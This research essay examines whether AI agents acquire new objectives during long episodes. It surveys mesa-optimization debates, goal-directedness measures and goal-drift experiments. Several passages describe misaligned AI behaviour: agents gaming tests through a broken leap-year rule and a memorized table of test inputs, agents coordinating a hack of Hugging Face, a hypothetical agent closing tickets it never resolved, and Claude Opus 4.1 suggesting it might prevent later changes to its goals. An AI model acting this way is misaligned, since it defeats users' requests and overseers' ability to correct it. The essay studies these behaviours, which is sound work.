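### One coding run, three objectives

In an invented case, a user gives a coding agent 200 tests and asks for a correct program that reads dates from invoices. After 400 rounds of editing and testing, 199 tests pass. The last test is wrong because it treats 29 February 2023 as a real date, although 2023 was not a leap year. The agent rewrites the program's leap-year rule and all 200 tests pass, but the program now accepts dates that don't exist.

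This run involves an inner loss if, for example, the agent's model has delta-rule layers. For every token, each of these layers takes a gradient step that improves a stored association, perhaps between a function's name and the file that contains the function. The weights fix the form of the loss, so it would be the same if the user had asked for a poem, and it has no term for tests or invoices.

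The context specifies both the request for a correct program and the test score as targets. The agent pursues such targets because training gave it a disposition to carry out requests and raise scores. Given a different request, the agent would pursue something else because of the same disposition, just as a bandit learner with a different record of wins would prefer another arm.

The agent would have acquired an objective within the episode if the 400 rounds had made it pursue a perfect score even when that meant making the program incorrect. The broken leap-year rule does not establish this, because the agent may have cared too much about scores from the start and only now met a case where the score and the request conflict. A fresh copy of the agent could be tested with the same request and program but no record of the 400 rounds. If the fresh copy also breaks the rule, the episode only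 gave the agent an opportunity to act on a tendency it already had. If it reports the faulty test to the user instead, something in the record led the original agent to break the rule.

Real coding agents also satisfy their tests better than their specifications. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 programming tasks, from a small parser to an operating system kernel. The visible tests covered single features, and the hidden tests combined them. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a hidden test might do both in one query. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones. The gap at the 90th percentile grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the size of the program. One agent, asked for a compiler, produced a 2,900-line table of memorized test inputs.

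Zhao and colleagues call this gap reward hacking, but it is ambiguous evidence of a goal. Weaker models had larger gaps, possibly because they couldn't make the features work together. The memorized table is harder to explain that way. The gap also persisted as the agents made more rounds of changes, and it grew in several setups. This could mean that the agents developed a goal of passing tests as they worked, or that they kept patching single features without repairing the overall design.

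A target in the context can come from someone other than the user. In July 2026, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the agents coordinated the hack over several days on a shared, unsanctioned message board. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, writes that hundreds of agents adopted this goal from another AI agent, not from any human. If an agent took up the plan partway through other work, hacking the site would meet the definition of an episode-acquired objective. The mechanism could still be ordinary, because an agent disposed to carry out requests may carry out one from the wrong source.

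### Search and control

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the mesa-objective, which a mesa-optimizer uses in its own search, from the behavioral objective, which an observer would infer from what the system does. They say that even a brick arguably has a behavioral objective, the trivial one of behaving as it does. "Raise the test score" describes the coding agent's last edit well, so it is at least a behavioral objective. Calling it a mesa-objective would require finding a search that compares possible edits by the scores they would produce. If the model reasons in writing, part of that search might be visible. For example, the agent might list three possible edits, estimate the score for each and choose the one with the highest estimate.

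The alignment researcher Abram Demski finds the search requirement too narrow. *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* separates mesa-search, where a system runs an internal search such as a planning algorithm, from mesa-control, which covers any effective way of steering toward an objective, including thermostat-like rules and memorized interventions. Demski argues that two systems that steer equally well are equally concerning. He also argues that search has no clear boundary, because methods range gradually from brute force through Newton's method, direct formulas and decision trees to lookup tables. For example, the mesa-layer discussed earlier could invert its matrix directly or approach the answer by repeated correction. Only the second method looks like search, but both would give the same output.

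Richard Ngo objected that every competent policy would then be a mesa-controller. Demski responded by excluding totally myopic systems, such as one that answers each question well without regard for what happens afterward. The table applies both ideas to three systems.

| System | Internal search on an explicit objective | Steering of later outcomes | What the context supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
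| Regression transformer | Debatable, since its weights contain only the update step | None | The examples to fit |
| Bandit learner | Not established | Yes, over a series of pulls | The rewards that show which arm is best |
| Coding agent | Sometimes visible in written reasoning | Yes, over hundreds of steps | The request, the scores and possibly a new goal |

The bandit learner is the clearest example of a mesa-controller, because it gives up reward on an early pull to get more later. But its aim of collecting reward comes from training, so a system can be a mesa-controller without having a new goal.

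Demski also considers a stricter criterion, under which the system must represent its objective separately from its knowledge of the world and combine the two to plan. A system without this separation might learn one harmful behavior, but there would be little reason to expect it to show others that serve the same end. For example, a coding agent that had only learned to bend a rule to fit a test would not be expected to also delete failing tests or edit the script that reports the score. An agent that represented a higher score as its objective could arrive at all three behaviors.

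Some people on alignment forums responded to the experiments on gradient descent in transformers with a different objection, that minimizing a numerical function is harmless in itself. For example, a program that minimizes (x² − 2)² only finds the square root of 2 or its negative. On this view, most of the danger people associate with optimizers arises only when the function scores outputs by their consequences in the world. Others replied that the original definition has no such condition, and that adding it would mean ordinary training is not optimization either.

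The objection holds for inner losses, though the reply is right about the word "objective". A regression transformer fits numbers it has already read, and its predictions can't change them. The coding agent's score is also a number, but the agent can change it by editing files, so trying to raise it can do damage.

### Measures of goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, give this distinction a precise form. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), compares how well two hypotheses predict a system's actions. One hypothesis is that the system chooses at random. The other is that it pursues a given utility with some degree of competence β, so that for a single decision

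probability of an action ∝ exp(β × expected utility)

The measure uses the β that best predicts the agent's actions. Suppose a mouse can go left or right, and the utility is +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. If the mouse goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, the best β is log 2. The average log probability of its actions is then −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing, so MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. So does a mouse that always avoids it, because consistently minimizing a utility is no more likely to happen by accident than consistently maximizing it.

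MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system's MEG is zero for anything its actions cannot affect. A regression transformer therefore scores zero with respect to the next label, which its prediction doesn't affect, but it could score high with respect to its prediction error. The score depends heavily on the choice of variables, and any deterministic system gets the maximum score with respect to its own actions. In the coding run, a high score for "tests passed" would mean little until the agent faced cases where passing a test and writing a correct program required different edits.

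One of their theorems explains why a subgoal is easy to mistake for a final goal. If an agent's actions affect an outcome only through some intermediate variable, the agent must appear at least as goal-directed toward that variable as toward the outcome. Suppose the user accepts a program if and only if all 200 tests pass. A coding agent that wants only acceptance will appear at least as goal-directed toward passing the tests as toward acceptance. To tell which goal the agent has, one has to observe it in a setting where acceptance no longer depends on passing the tests.

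A low score can also have a simpler cause, which is that the agent lacks the necessary skill. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore measure how fully a model uses the abilities it has. If R is its average result, R₀ the result of acting at random and R* the result it would get by using its relevant abilities fully, then its goal-directedness is

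(R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

In one task, each model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using noisy measurements of their heights. The researchers estimated each model's measuring skill by asking it, in a separate task, to report the height of a single block. Suppose random pairs average 15 cm, a model's measuring skill would allow 17 cm, and it builds towers of 16.5 cm. The model gains 1.5 cm over random pairs out of a possible 2 cm, so its score is 0.75.

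They tested eight models in the spring of 2025, and all of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured every block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and continued without doing so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. The context could also change how much effort a model made. Gemini 2.0 Flash did somewhat better when prompted to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter.

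This measure would be useful for a long coding run, but it couldn't establish on its own that the agent had acquired a new goal. A falling score over 400 rounds would show that the agent was using less of its ability to write a correct program. That could be because it had a new goal or because it had stopped trying very hard. Everitt and colleagues point out that their method covers only the goal in the prompt, not any others, such as those from fine-tuning.

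### Where an acquired goal could be stored

Because its weights are frozen, the coding agent follows the same policy at step 400 as at step 1, and only its history differs. Training determined how it would respond to every possible history, but it can still acquire a new goal from its context in the same sense that a regression transformer acquires a slope. If the transformer is given the pairs (1, 5) and (2, 10), training determines how it fits them, but the slope of 5 comes from the pairs.

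A long record of test runs might also just bring out a tendency to chase test scores that the model already had, much as a few examples can help a model recognize a task it learned in training. The goal would count as episode-acquired if it had no influence at the start of the context, even though its content came from training.

A standard transformer has no private memory apart from this history. Software usually caches the keys and values for earlier tokens to save time, but they follow from the text and the weights, so rerunning the model on the same text without the cache would reproduce them, apart from rounding. The only random step is the software's choice of the next token, which becomes part of the text. The agent therefore can't choose randomly between two aims and store the result privately. Unless it writes something that reflects the choice, it faces the same choice again at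 the next step.

Any goal the agent has at step 400 must therefore be recoverable from the text, but the text need not state it. The agent may have written "get to 200/200" in its notes, or the goal may be unstated and depend on the combined effect of 400 test reports. A search of the log for statements of purpose would find the note but could miss the unstated goal.

A goal could outlast the words that produced it if the software drops old text but keeps activations that the model computed while it could still read that text. The same could happen with delta-rule layers, whose memories can keep traces of earlier tokens until later ones overwrite them. After compaction, however, a goal is usually lost unless the remaining text conveys it.

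An experimenter can use these facts to find out what a suspected goal depends on. The simplest way is to delete part of the history, clear every cache, and rerun the agent from the point where it met the faulty test. If it now reports the fault instead of breaking the leap-year rule, the deleted text mattered. Deleting the same amount of unrelated text is a useful control, because a shorter context may change behavior by itself. The experimenter can also paste only the scores, only the edits, or only the agent's notes into a fresh copy's context. If one sentence from the notes is enough to make the copy break the rule, that sentence is working as an instruction and could survive many rounds of compaction.

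### Mistaken belief, habit, subgoal or new goal

Deleting text from the context can show which text causes a behavior without showing how. The 400 rounds might have given the coding agent a new goal, but there are at least three other explanations. It might have come to trust the tests so much that it believes 29 February 2023 was a real date. It might be continuing a pattern in its context, in which an edit to the date rules follows each failed test. Or it might still be trying to satisfy the user and expect the user to reject any program with a failing test.

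These explanations predict different responses to changes in the situation. In the table, "keeps" means the agent leaves the broken leap-year rule in place, and "restores" means it repairs the rule. The middle column describes a rerun from just before the edit.

| Explanation | The user proves that the test is wrong | The file with the rule is locked, but other files are open | The user will judge the program only on real invoices |
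|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken belief about the date | Restores | Makes the program accept the date some other way | Keeps |
| Habit copied from the context | Keeps | Retries the locked file or stops | Keeps |
| Subgoal of getting the program accepted | Keeps | Makes the program accept the date some other way | Restores |
| New goal of a perfect score | Keeps | Makes the program accept the date some other way | Keeps |

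No single column identifies a new goal, but all of them together do, provided that the fresh copy behaves differently. The locked file tests for flexibility, which is part of the definition of a goal. Levine makes a similar point with a thermostat. If someone connects its output to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it will chill the room it was supposed to warm, because each drop in temperature makes it run the air conditioner more. The thermostat can control the temperature only through one fixed route. An agent that still reaches the same result after such changes must be tracking which actions produce it.

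Persistence alone is weaker evidence of an objective. Everitt and colleagues considered using the number of times a model measured a block as a sign of its motivation, but they warned that some models get stuck repeating the same output, so a high count might not reflect effort.

The test for a mistaken belief works only if the agent accepts the correction. An agent that distrusts the user's proof would keep the broken rule, just as an agent with a new goal would. More generally, Levine notes that the same behavior fits many pairings of a goal with a model of the world, and that no amount of behavior can reveal both without further assumptions.

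Even if an agent's goal is known, its beliefs can make it behave in surprising ways. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and correctly predicts the effects of both. Some patients then start taking another drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. The AI might have either of two models of the disease that fit all the earlier data equally well. Under one model, treatment A works for 20% of these patients and treatment B for 80%, while under the other, A works for 80% and B for 40%. An observer who holds the first model and sees the AI choose A might think it had stopped trying to cure people, although its goal had not changed.

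One way around this is to look for the beliefs inside the model. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B move toward a goal square on a grid described in text. They trained a small network to reconstruct the model's picture of the grid from its activations. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one, so the model may have made many of its mistakes while pursuing the correct goal with an inaccurate picture of the grid. Some of this agreement could be chance, because there were only four possible moves and more than one was often right.

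It is also uncertain whether these maps guided the model's moves. When Arghal and colleagues altered activations in a single layer, at the positions where they had read the map, the moves did not change. Altering activations in all layers at once did change the moves, but only when they altered them at certain positions. A similar method might show whether the coding agent's model represents 29 February 2023 as a real date, but showing that this representation made the agent break the rule would require a successful intervention.

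The same study includes a test for subgoals. In one version of the grid, the agent needed a key to open a door that blocked its way, and it always fetched the key. In another, the researchers removed the door but left the key, so an agent that wanted the key only to open the door should have ignored it. The agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were toward the key. When there were two equally short routes to the goal, with a useless key on one of them, the agent collected the key in 67% of runs. The researchers suspect that the model had learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games. A useless object can therefore attract an agent even if the agent did not come to want it during the episode.

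The coding case would be clearer if getting a perfect score directly conflicted with the instructions. The user could write, "If a test is wrong, leave it failing and tell me." Breaking this rule could not be blamed on a vague request, and it would be a poor way to please the user. The experimenter could then vary how much damage to the program a perfect score requires, from accepting one nonexistent date to misreading half of the real invoices. If the agent at step 400 accepts much more damage than the fresh copy does, finds new ways to raise the score when the old ones are blocked, and shows that it understands the instruction, the 400 rounds have probably given it a goal it did not have at the start.

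## Reasons to expect or doubt that agents acquire objectives in an episode

Alignment researchers have argued since 2020 about what result to expect from that experiment. Some of their arguments depend on the network containing a learning algorithm, while others require only that the agent read its own writing and act on it.

### The dispute over an emergent learner

The 2020 debate was about the bandit and photograph experiments of Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues. Matt Botvinick, whose group at Google's DeepMind ran them, had described in an interview how a second learning algorithm appeared even though the group had not set out to build one. They concluded that this requires only a network with memory, reinforcement learning to set its weights, and a series of similar tasks. Adam Scholl found this alarming and, because these conditions are common, took the result as tentative evidence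 that training has a strong tendency to produce mesa-optimizers.

Rohin Shah replied that the result follows from basic theory. A network that plays Pong moves its paddle according to where the ball is, which surprises nobody. Similarly, a bandit player can't see which arm is best, so any good policy has to depend on the record of past pulls. Shah accepted that the network learns through its activations and that this can be called a separate learning algorithm, but objected to treating the result as new information about what happens inside the network.

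This reply can be illustrated with made-up numbers. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance that training puts a search process into such a network. Suppose also that a network with search would have a 99% chance of improving during a bandit episode, and that a network without search that had trained on thousands of bandits would have a 95% chance. Seeing the improvement should then raise their estimate that the network has search from 10% to only 10.4%. If "mesa-optimization" instead means any learning without weight changes, the result is still uninformative, because Shah could not imagine an intelligent system trained by reinforcement learning that lacked such learning. Hubinger agreed that the experiments were not evidence about the internal structure of models.

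Another participant suggested that a fixed rule might be enough for the photographs. The network could choose the picture that had recently earned the most reward in 90% of trials and choose at random in the rest. Defenders of the experiments answered that such rules are suboptimal and that trained networks track the quantities an ideal player would need. Mikulik and colleagues' results support them. But tracking those quantities isn't search either, so Shah's objection still applies.

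*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) considers separately when a trained model will be an optimizer and what its objective will be. The 2020 dispute was mostly about the first question. Even if Scholl was right about that, the networks in these experiments pursued the reward that training had taught them to pursue.

Scholl also asked why people don't regularly suffer disastrous conflicts between two learning algorithms if, as Botvinick's group proposed, the brain contains one that gives rise to another. One answer in the debate was that an inner alignment failure need not look like a malfunction. A person or an agent with an unintended goal may function perfectly well, because staying alive and competent helps with nearly any goal. Competent work on a long task is therefore weak evidence that an agent's objective has stayed the same.

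### Why training might produce an inner learner

Abram Demski was puzzled that an inner learner would form at all, since the outer algorithm already estimates which states and actions lead to reward, and training might simply make those estimates accurate. Demski suggested two possible reasons. The first is that the outer algorithm learns slowly when reward is sparse, and an inner learner with its own reward function would get feedback sooner. In a game that gives reward only for winning, for example, the inner reward function could reward every captured piece. The second, which Demski considered more likely, is that the outer algorithm's learning rate is too slow or too inflexible for the task, and an inner learner can adjust its own.

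Hubinger added a reason based on timing. The outer algorithm can't learn from an action until the network has taken it and received the reward. If choosing a good action requires learning something first, the network has to do that learning itself. This is clearest when the outer algorithm changes the weights only at the end of an episode, because until then only the network can learn.

One objection to this argument was that a developer can update the weights after every step, and a network trained that way on bandits would probably still learn to learn. The objector preferred an explanation close to Demski's second one. A bandit player has to keep track of what each arm has paid. A network can do this directly in its activations by adding one to a count of wins. A gradient step can only move the weights a little in whatever direction reduces the loss, and there may be no short series of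 such steps that leads to the right count.

A further reason is specialization. OpenAI's Dactyl project used a general reinforcement learning algorithm to train a network that controls a robot hand. By training on many simulated versions of the hand, the network learned to adapt to a new one from very little experience. It probably adapts orders of magnitude faster than the general algorithm could, but it would be useless for a video game, which the general algorithm could also learn.

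Hubinger's timing argument applies even more strongly to deployed agents because their weights are frozen, so it is reasonable to expect them to learn within an episode. But of these reasons, only sparse reward gives the inner learner its own standard of success. An agent that only learns faster or keeps better counts can use what it learns to do exactly what its user asked.

### From locating a task to learning one

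How far an agent could depart from its training depends on what kind of learning this is. Demski illustrated the range with a model that predicts the weather. In the simplest world, rain always lasts two days, and the model learns this rule in training. In a more complicated world, rain tends to follow rain, but how strongly varies from place to place. The model could then keep count and estimate the chance of rain after a rainy day as

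(times rain has followed rain + 1) / (rainy days so far + 2)

If rain has followed 8 of the last 10 rainy days, the model estimates a 75% chance of rain after the next rainy day. If rain has followed only 2 of them, it estimates 25%. The model now learns from its context, although nothing in it resembles a new agent. If the patterns keep changing, for example from alternating wet and dry days in one month to a cycle of two wet days and one dry day in the next, training may produce a general way of learning more easily than a separate rule for every pattern.

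This range runs from models that only locate a task they already know to models that learn on the fly. GPT-3 was probably only locating a known task when a few sums in its prompt led it to do arithmetic. Writing a Harry Potter parody falls somewhere in between, because the model has seen the books and many styles but perhaps not the combination. Shah thought the difference was one of degree. Demski agreed that the boundary is fuzzy but argued that a model's place in the range matters for safety, because training tightly constrains a system that only locates tasks but leaves one that learns on the fly more room to become good at something its developers never intended. Demski therefore came to expect more problems with inner alignment, even after conceding that the bandit experiments provided only a little evidence.

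This inference combines learning new facts or methods with acquiring a new goal, but an agent can do the first without the second. An agent can learn an unfamiliar programming language from its documentation, which is well toward the learning end, and still use it to write the program its user requested. Similarly, the regression networks described earlier learned slopes far outside their training range but kept reducing the same error. Flexibility about facts and methods makes a new goal more dangerous if the agent acquires one, but it is much weaker evidence that the agent will do so.

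### A reward function of the agent's own

Demski's point about sparse reward comes closest to describing how an agent could acquire new objectives. *What is inner alignment?* describes a setting where this would matter, a variant of the *RL²* arrangement in which the agent receives reward in training but not at test time. Deployed agents are in a similar position. A coding agent sees test results and error messages but receives no number that measures how well it has served the user, so it has to judge its progress by something it can observe.

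A single episode could create such a stand-in in a customer-support agent whose inner learner uses temporal-difference learning. Suppose the user approves every time the agent closes a ticket during the first hour, so the learner gives closing tickets a high estimated value. The user then leaves for two days. If the learner treats silence as a reward of zero, the value falls from 2 to 1, then ½, then ¼, using the discount factor of ½ from the earlier example. But if the learner treats silence as missing information and makes no update, the value stays at 2. The agent may then keep closing tickets, including those of customers it has not helped.

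In this example, the weights contain only a procedure for valuing whatever comes before approval, and the episode supplies the target. If the agent kept pursuing that target in new ways, it would count as an objective acquired in the episode. Nobody has shown that language-model agents work like this. The error signal found in Llama 3 could be part of such a procedure, but the study that found it used short tasks with explicit rewards.

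The main reply is that training penalizes bad stand-ins. An agent that closes unresolved tickets in training earns less reward, so the outer algorithm makes that behavior rarer. This is a good reply for situations that are common in training, but the pressure against a stand-in depends on how often it fails as well as how badly.

Suppose a stand-in objective speeds up learning, which raises the average reward per training episode by 0.01. It misleads the agent only after step 2,000, and the agent then loses the whole reward of 1. If only one training episode in 10,000 lasts that long, the average loss is 0.0001, a hundredth of the benefit, so training favors the stand-in. But if every deployed episode goes past step 2,000, the stand-in misleads the agent in all of them.

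Longer training episodes would change this calculation, as would a stand-in that remains accurate outside the training range. An agent trained on a wide variety of tasks may have had to learn a measure of progress close to the real one, because cruder measures would have failed on some of them. That makes varied training a reasonable defense, and it is why researchers proposed it for the agent that kept following a misleading partner.

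Deployment episodes can also be stranger than training episodes, which is one reason people at Redwood Research worry about goals that first appear in deployment. An AI might consider ambitious strategies for scoring well only once it is clearly working in the real world, with access to more computing power and more chances to influence people. This could happen without an inner reward function, because an ordinary disposition to do well on tasks may lead to different plans when the agent has more options.

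The harm a poor stand-in does depends on whether the agent can plan. An agent that only repeats what has worked will close tickets in familiar ways, while one that plans could discover that it can edit the database where the tickets are stored. *Why almost every RL agent does learned optimization* classifies the *RL²* result as learned optimization and separately argues that planning algorithms will probably emerge as developers scale up reinforcement learning. If they do, the simple inner learners of 2016 are a poor guide to how flexibly later agents would pursue a stand-in.

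### Reaching a new goal by reasoning

In 2025, Seth Herd described how an agent might acquire an objective through its written reasoning. In his example, a capable and well-behaved agent is evaluating a product for a user. It sorts reviews into real and fake ones, then asks itself why it was sorting them and recalls that it wanted to compare the product with others. After making the comparison, it asks why it did that and recalls that the user had requested it. Usually it would then hand over the results, but it could also ask why it does what users request.

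This habit of asking is useful because an agent that forgets what a subtask is for will waste effort on it. Developers therefore train agents to keep track of their reasons. Herd sees no sharp line that would confine the habit to subtasks. The agent would also have to work out what its most basic goals are, because they are implicit in its weights and not written down where it can look them up. Several descriptions of those goals would fit its past behavior equally well.

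An agent might conclude that it exists to help people as its developers intended. It might also conclude that "following instructions" has only ever meant acting on text in its context, and that it can supply that text itself. Or it might ask what harmlessness would require if it ran the world, and decide that it should force people to be safe. Herd doesn't claim that any particular conclusion is likely. The concern is that the intended conclusion has to be more likely than all the others combined.

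An agent could acquire an objective by writing a conclusion into its context that changes what it pursues. It would read the conclusion again at later steps, as it would read an instruction. This doesn't require gradient descent in the activations.

A traditional objection is that a goal-directed agent has no reason to change its goal. An agent that wants to fetch coffee will not get the coffee by deciding to want something else. Herd agrees, but points out that misunderstanding a goal also makes it harder to achieve. An agent could therefore reinterpret its goal while honestly trying to serve it better.

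Developers also train agents on long tasks, and an agent that abandons its task halfway earns no reward. This discourages chains of thought that lead the agent to change its goal. Herd replies that this pressure weakens as the behavior becomes rare, so training removes only roughly as much of it as shows up in training. The same training rewards agents for interpreting requests and for moving between goals and subgoals, so it also strengthens the skills an agent would need to reconsider its goal.

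Another objection is that following instructions may be like thirst. Wondering why people get thirsty, or even wishing not to, doesn't make a person less thirsty. Developers have used an enormous amount of computation to make models follow instructions, so perhaps no conclusion a model reaches in words could override that tendency. Herd responds with the example of hunger strikers, who reason their way to a goal that overrides one of their strongest drives. They remain hungry but refuse to eat, and some die. The example shows that reasoning can override a drive, but not how often an agent's reasoning would.

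When Herd wrote, he knew of no experiment that tested how reasoning about goals affects a model's goals, so he tried a single long conversation with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. The model could produce many of the relevant arguments itself but needed a lot of prodding to explore them in depth. This is consistent with the risk being small for an agent doing an ordinary task and growing as agents reason for longer. Redwood Research speculates that more capable models may be more likely to arrive at ambitious misaligned goals by reflecting on what they want.

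Reflection could also make goals more stable. In the same conversation, Opus 4.1 suggested, partly unprompted, that it might prevent later changes to its own goals. An agent with several open-ended goals has a reason to do this, because a future change could defeat all of them. Herd once hoped that an agent would protect its assigned goal in this way, but came to doubt it. Before an agent locks in its goals, it has good reason to examine which ones it really has, and that examination could lead it away from the assigned goal.

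### Whether one long run would hold together

Many of these worries assume that an agent will pursue a consistent end over thousands of steps. In *1a3orn's Shortform*, 1a3orn doubts that making an AI more capable also makes it more coherent, meaning free of conflicting drives and consistently directed at the same purposes. People become more capable by earning money, studying or befriending the powerful, but they become more coherent by doing quite different things, such as taking long walks to reflect on what they have really wanted. People and language models also pick up tangled habits from their early training, long before they can examine them, and people who try to untangle theirs may spend a lifetime doing so.

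1a3orn found one objection to this more plausible than the rest, that a single run of a model might become coherent even if the model's weights never do. Another participant defended this view by arguing that a process that completes a job with thousands of actions in many different areas has to aim nearly all of them at the same result. 1a3orn largely agreed. On this view, the goal belongs to the run, even if the model that produces it has no consistent goal.

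However, a task only requires an agent to pursue that task coherently. An agent that consistently pursued something else would fail at it. The argument therefore gives developers a reason to build agents that can pursue an objective for a long time. It also explains how such agents could persist with a wrong objective, but not how they would acquire one.

Another participant offered a possible explanation, with a joke about two ferrets that control one person. One ferret wants bagels and the other wants to argue online. If the first sells the phone to buy three bagels and the second drops a box of a hundred bagels to type a reply, both lose. They would do better to cooperate and act as if they were maximizing

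min(c₁ × bagels, c₂ × time online)

where c₁ and c₂ set the terms of the compromise. Neither ferret had this objective at the start. An agent with conflicting drives might settle on a compromise during an episode in the same way, if its drives are enough like goals to bargain. 1a3orn doubts that they are, and thinks that data and the environment usually shape a mind more than its existing drives do.

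The exchange then turned to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a system called Agent-4 has to work out which of its many conflicting tendencies are its real goals. 1a3orn observed that Agent-4 is effectively one enormous run. If an agent runs for many times longer than it ever did in training, its behavior is more likely to drift, but it might also become incoherent. 1a3orn thought AI companies would not need to join their systems' contexts in this way. If they did, 1a3orn would be at least slightly more pessimistic.

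Single runs have since become very long, whether or not companies join contexts. Early users of GPT-6 Astra reported that it stayed coherent over billions of tokens in one thread, which gives some reason to doubt that long runs must become incoherent.

The chance that an agent is off task late in a long run depends on whether it tends to return to the task after leaving it. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance at each step of starting to pursue something other than its task. If it never returns, about 1% of runs will be off task after 100 steps and about 63% after 10,000. If an agent that is off task also has a 1 in 100 chance of returning at each step, perhaps because it rereads its instructions, the share of runs that are off task levels off at about 1%, however long they last.

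An agent that is merely confused may get back on track the next time it opens the file with its instructions, but one that plans around a new goal might avoid or rewrite that file, making it less likely to return to its original task. The danger of a long run therefore depends on how persistent the departures from the task are, which is hard to judge from the number of steps alone.

1a3orn also argued that current models don't seem to care much about anything beyond the instruction they are following. If they liked completing tasks for its own sake, they would try to obtain more tasks or persuade users to assign them, and they generally don't. A critic disagreed, citing experiments with OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in which the setup was varied to rule out confusion and plain instruction-following. The critic concluded that explaining the results also requires assuming that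 the models have preferences about what happens after the episode. Such preferences would come from training, not from the episode.

### If models learned in context only by counting

If language models turned out to learn in context by copying and counting, with nothing like gradient descent or search in their activations, Scholl's case for emergent mesa-optimizers would lose most of its relevance to them. The reasons to expect learning within an episode would still hold, because they don't depend on which algorithm does the learning. A weaker version of the argument about stand-ins for reward would also hold. For example, the support agent could acquire a preference for closing tickets by counting how often approval followed, provided that the count guided its later actions.

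Herd's argument would be unaffected, since it depends only on an agent acting on conclusions it has written down. Redwood Research's point about unfamiliar opportunities and the claim that long tasks require coherence would also be unaffected.

Confirming that in-context learning is optimization would do little to strengthen the case that agents acquire objectives in an episode. Kimi K3's delta-rule layers already take gradient steps, but on a loss that the context can't replace, so these layers alone are no reason to expect K3 to acquire objectives more readily than a standard transformer.

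## How agents' objectives change over long episodes

Researchers have run simpler versions of the invoice experiment. They give an agent an objective, let it work for dozens of steps, and measure whether its later actions still serve that objective. If those actions no longer do, the agent may have adopted a new goal, but it may also have lost track of an instruction or copied a pattern from its context.

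### A fund manager under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) measured what they call goal drift by putting language models in charge of a simulated investment fund (*Technical Report*). In the system prompt, which holds the standing instructions at the start of the context, they told the agent either to maximize profit or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The stocks fell into two groups, so money spent on one goal could not be spent on the other. During the simulation, the agent received news and emails with arguments for the other goal but no instruction to switch.

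The drift score measures how much less of its budget the agent put into the right stocks under pressure than without it. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2.

All four models drifted when the prompt only stated the goal. After 30 steps, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the assigned goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Drift almost disappeared when the prompt added that this was the agent's "one and only goal" and that it should ignore the other. A fund manager who keeps reading complaints from investors could reasonably conclude that the assignment has changed, and a clearer prompt corrects that misunderstanding. The most effective messages appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, for example by arguing that higher returns would help pension funds. These messages probably worked through dispositions the models already had from training.

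Another version of the task comes closer to testing whether an agent can acquire an objective. The agent first had to maximize profit until the fund reached a set size, then return to its main goal of cutting emissions. The concern is that an agent that pursues a means for long enough may adopt it as an end. In every model, drift grew with the length of the first phase. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted little even after 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens. Claude's purchases showed no drift in 240 runs, and at worst it failed to sell a few of the old stocks.

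Failing to sell was also the more common fault in the other models. Without opposing messages, Claude 3.5 Haiku bought almost entirely the right stocks after the switch but held on to old ones. An agent that had adopted profit as its goal would have kept buying profitable stocks, so Haiku seems to have followed only half of its instructions, which explicitly told it to sell as well.

To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the whole first phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Drift was much lower in nearly every case, so the distance between the instruction and the later decisions could not explain it. Next they kept the user's messages from the first phase but replaced everything the agent had done with random strings. Drift now increased with the length of the phase, and the models that had drifted most before tended to do so again.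 The agents seem to have continued the kind of output they found in their context, although most of the correlations behind this conclusion were not statistically significant. The drift score also has a weakness, because an agent that only repeats random strings buys no stocks and so gets the maximum score without pursuing any objective.

At the end of each run, the researchers asked the agent to state its goal. In the hardest version, GPT-4o mini named a goal different from its assigned one in a large majority of runs, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. Across the models, the stated goals matched how the agents had traded. These answers don't establish that an agent had acquired a new goal, because a model can answer by describing the trades in its context, even if the goal it names never guided them.

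### Drift taken over from a weaker model

Newer models drift much less under this kind of pressure. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) gave the profit goal to GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-235B, and to Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with and without extended reasoning. Apart from minor fluctuations, none of these models drifted in 30 steps, while GPT-4o mini still did.

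Menon and colleagues then had GPT-4o mini run the fund for 30 steps, during which it drifted. They gave its entire history to a newer model, which ran the fund for ten more steps. Qwen3 and the non-reasoning Gemini generally drifted further. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude usually identified the right goal but pursued it poorly. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini reliably corrected the drift.

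The models that departed from their objective had kept to it when they faced the same kind of arguments with their own history in context, so the arguments alone do not explain the change. This time, the context contained a record of another agent acting on those arguments. A model might continue the pattern in that record, or it might treat the record as evidence of the firm's policy. A person who took over a fund after 30 quarters of such trading could also infer that the firm had changed its policy.

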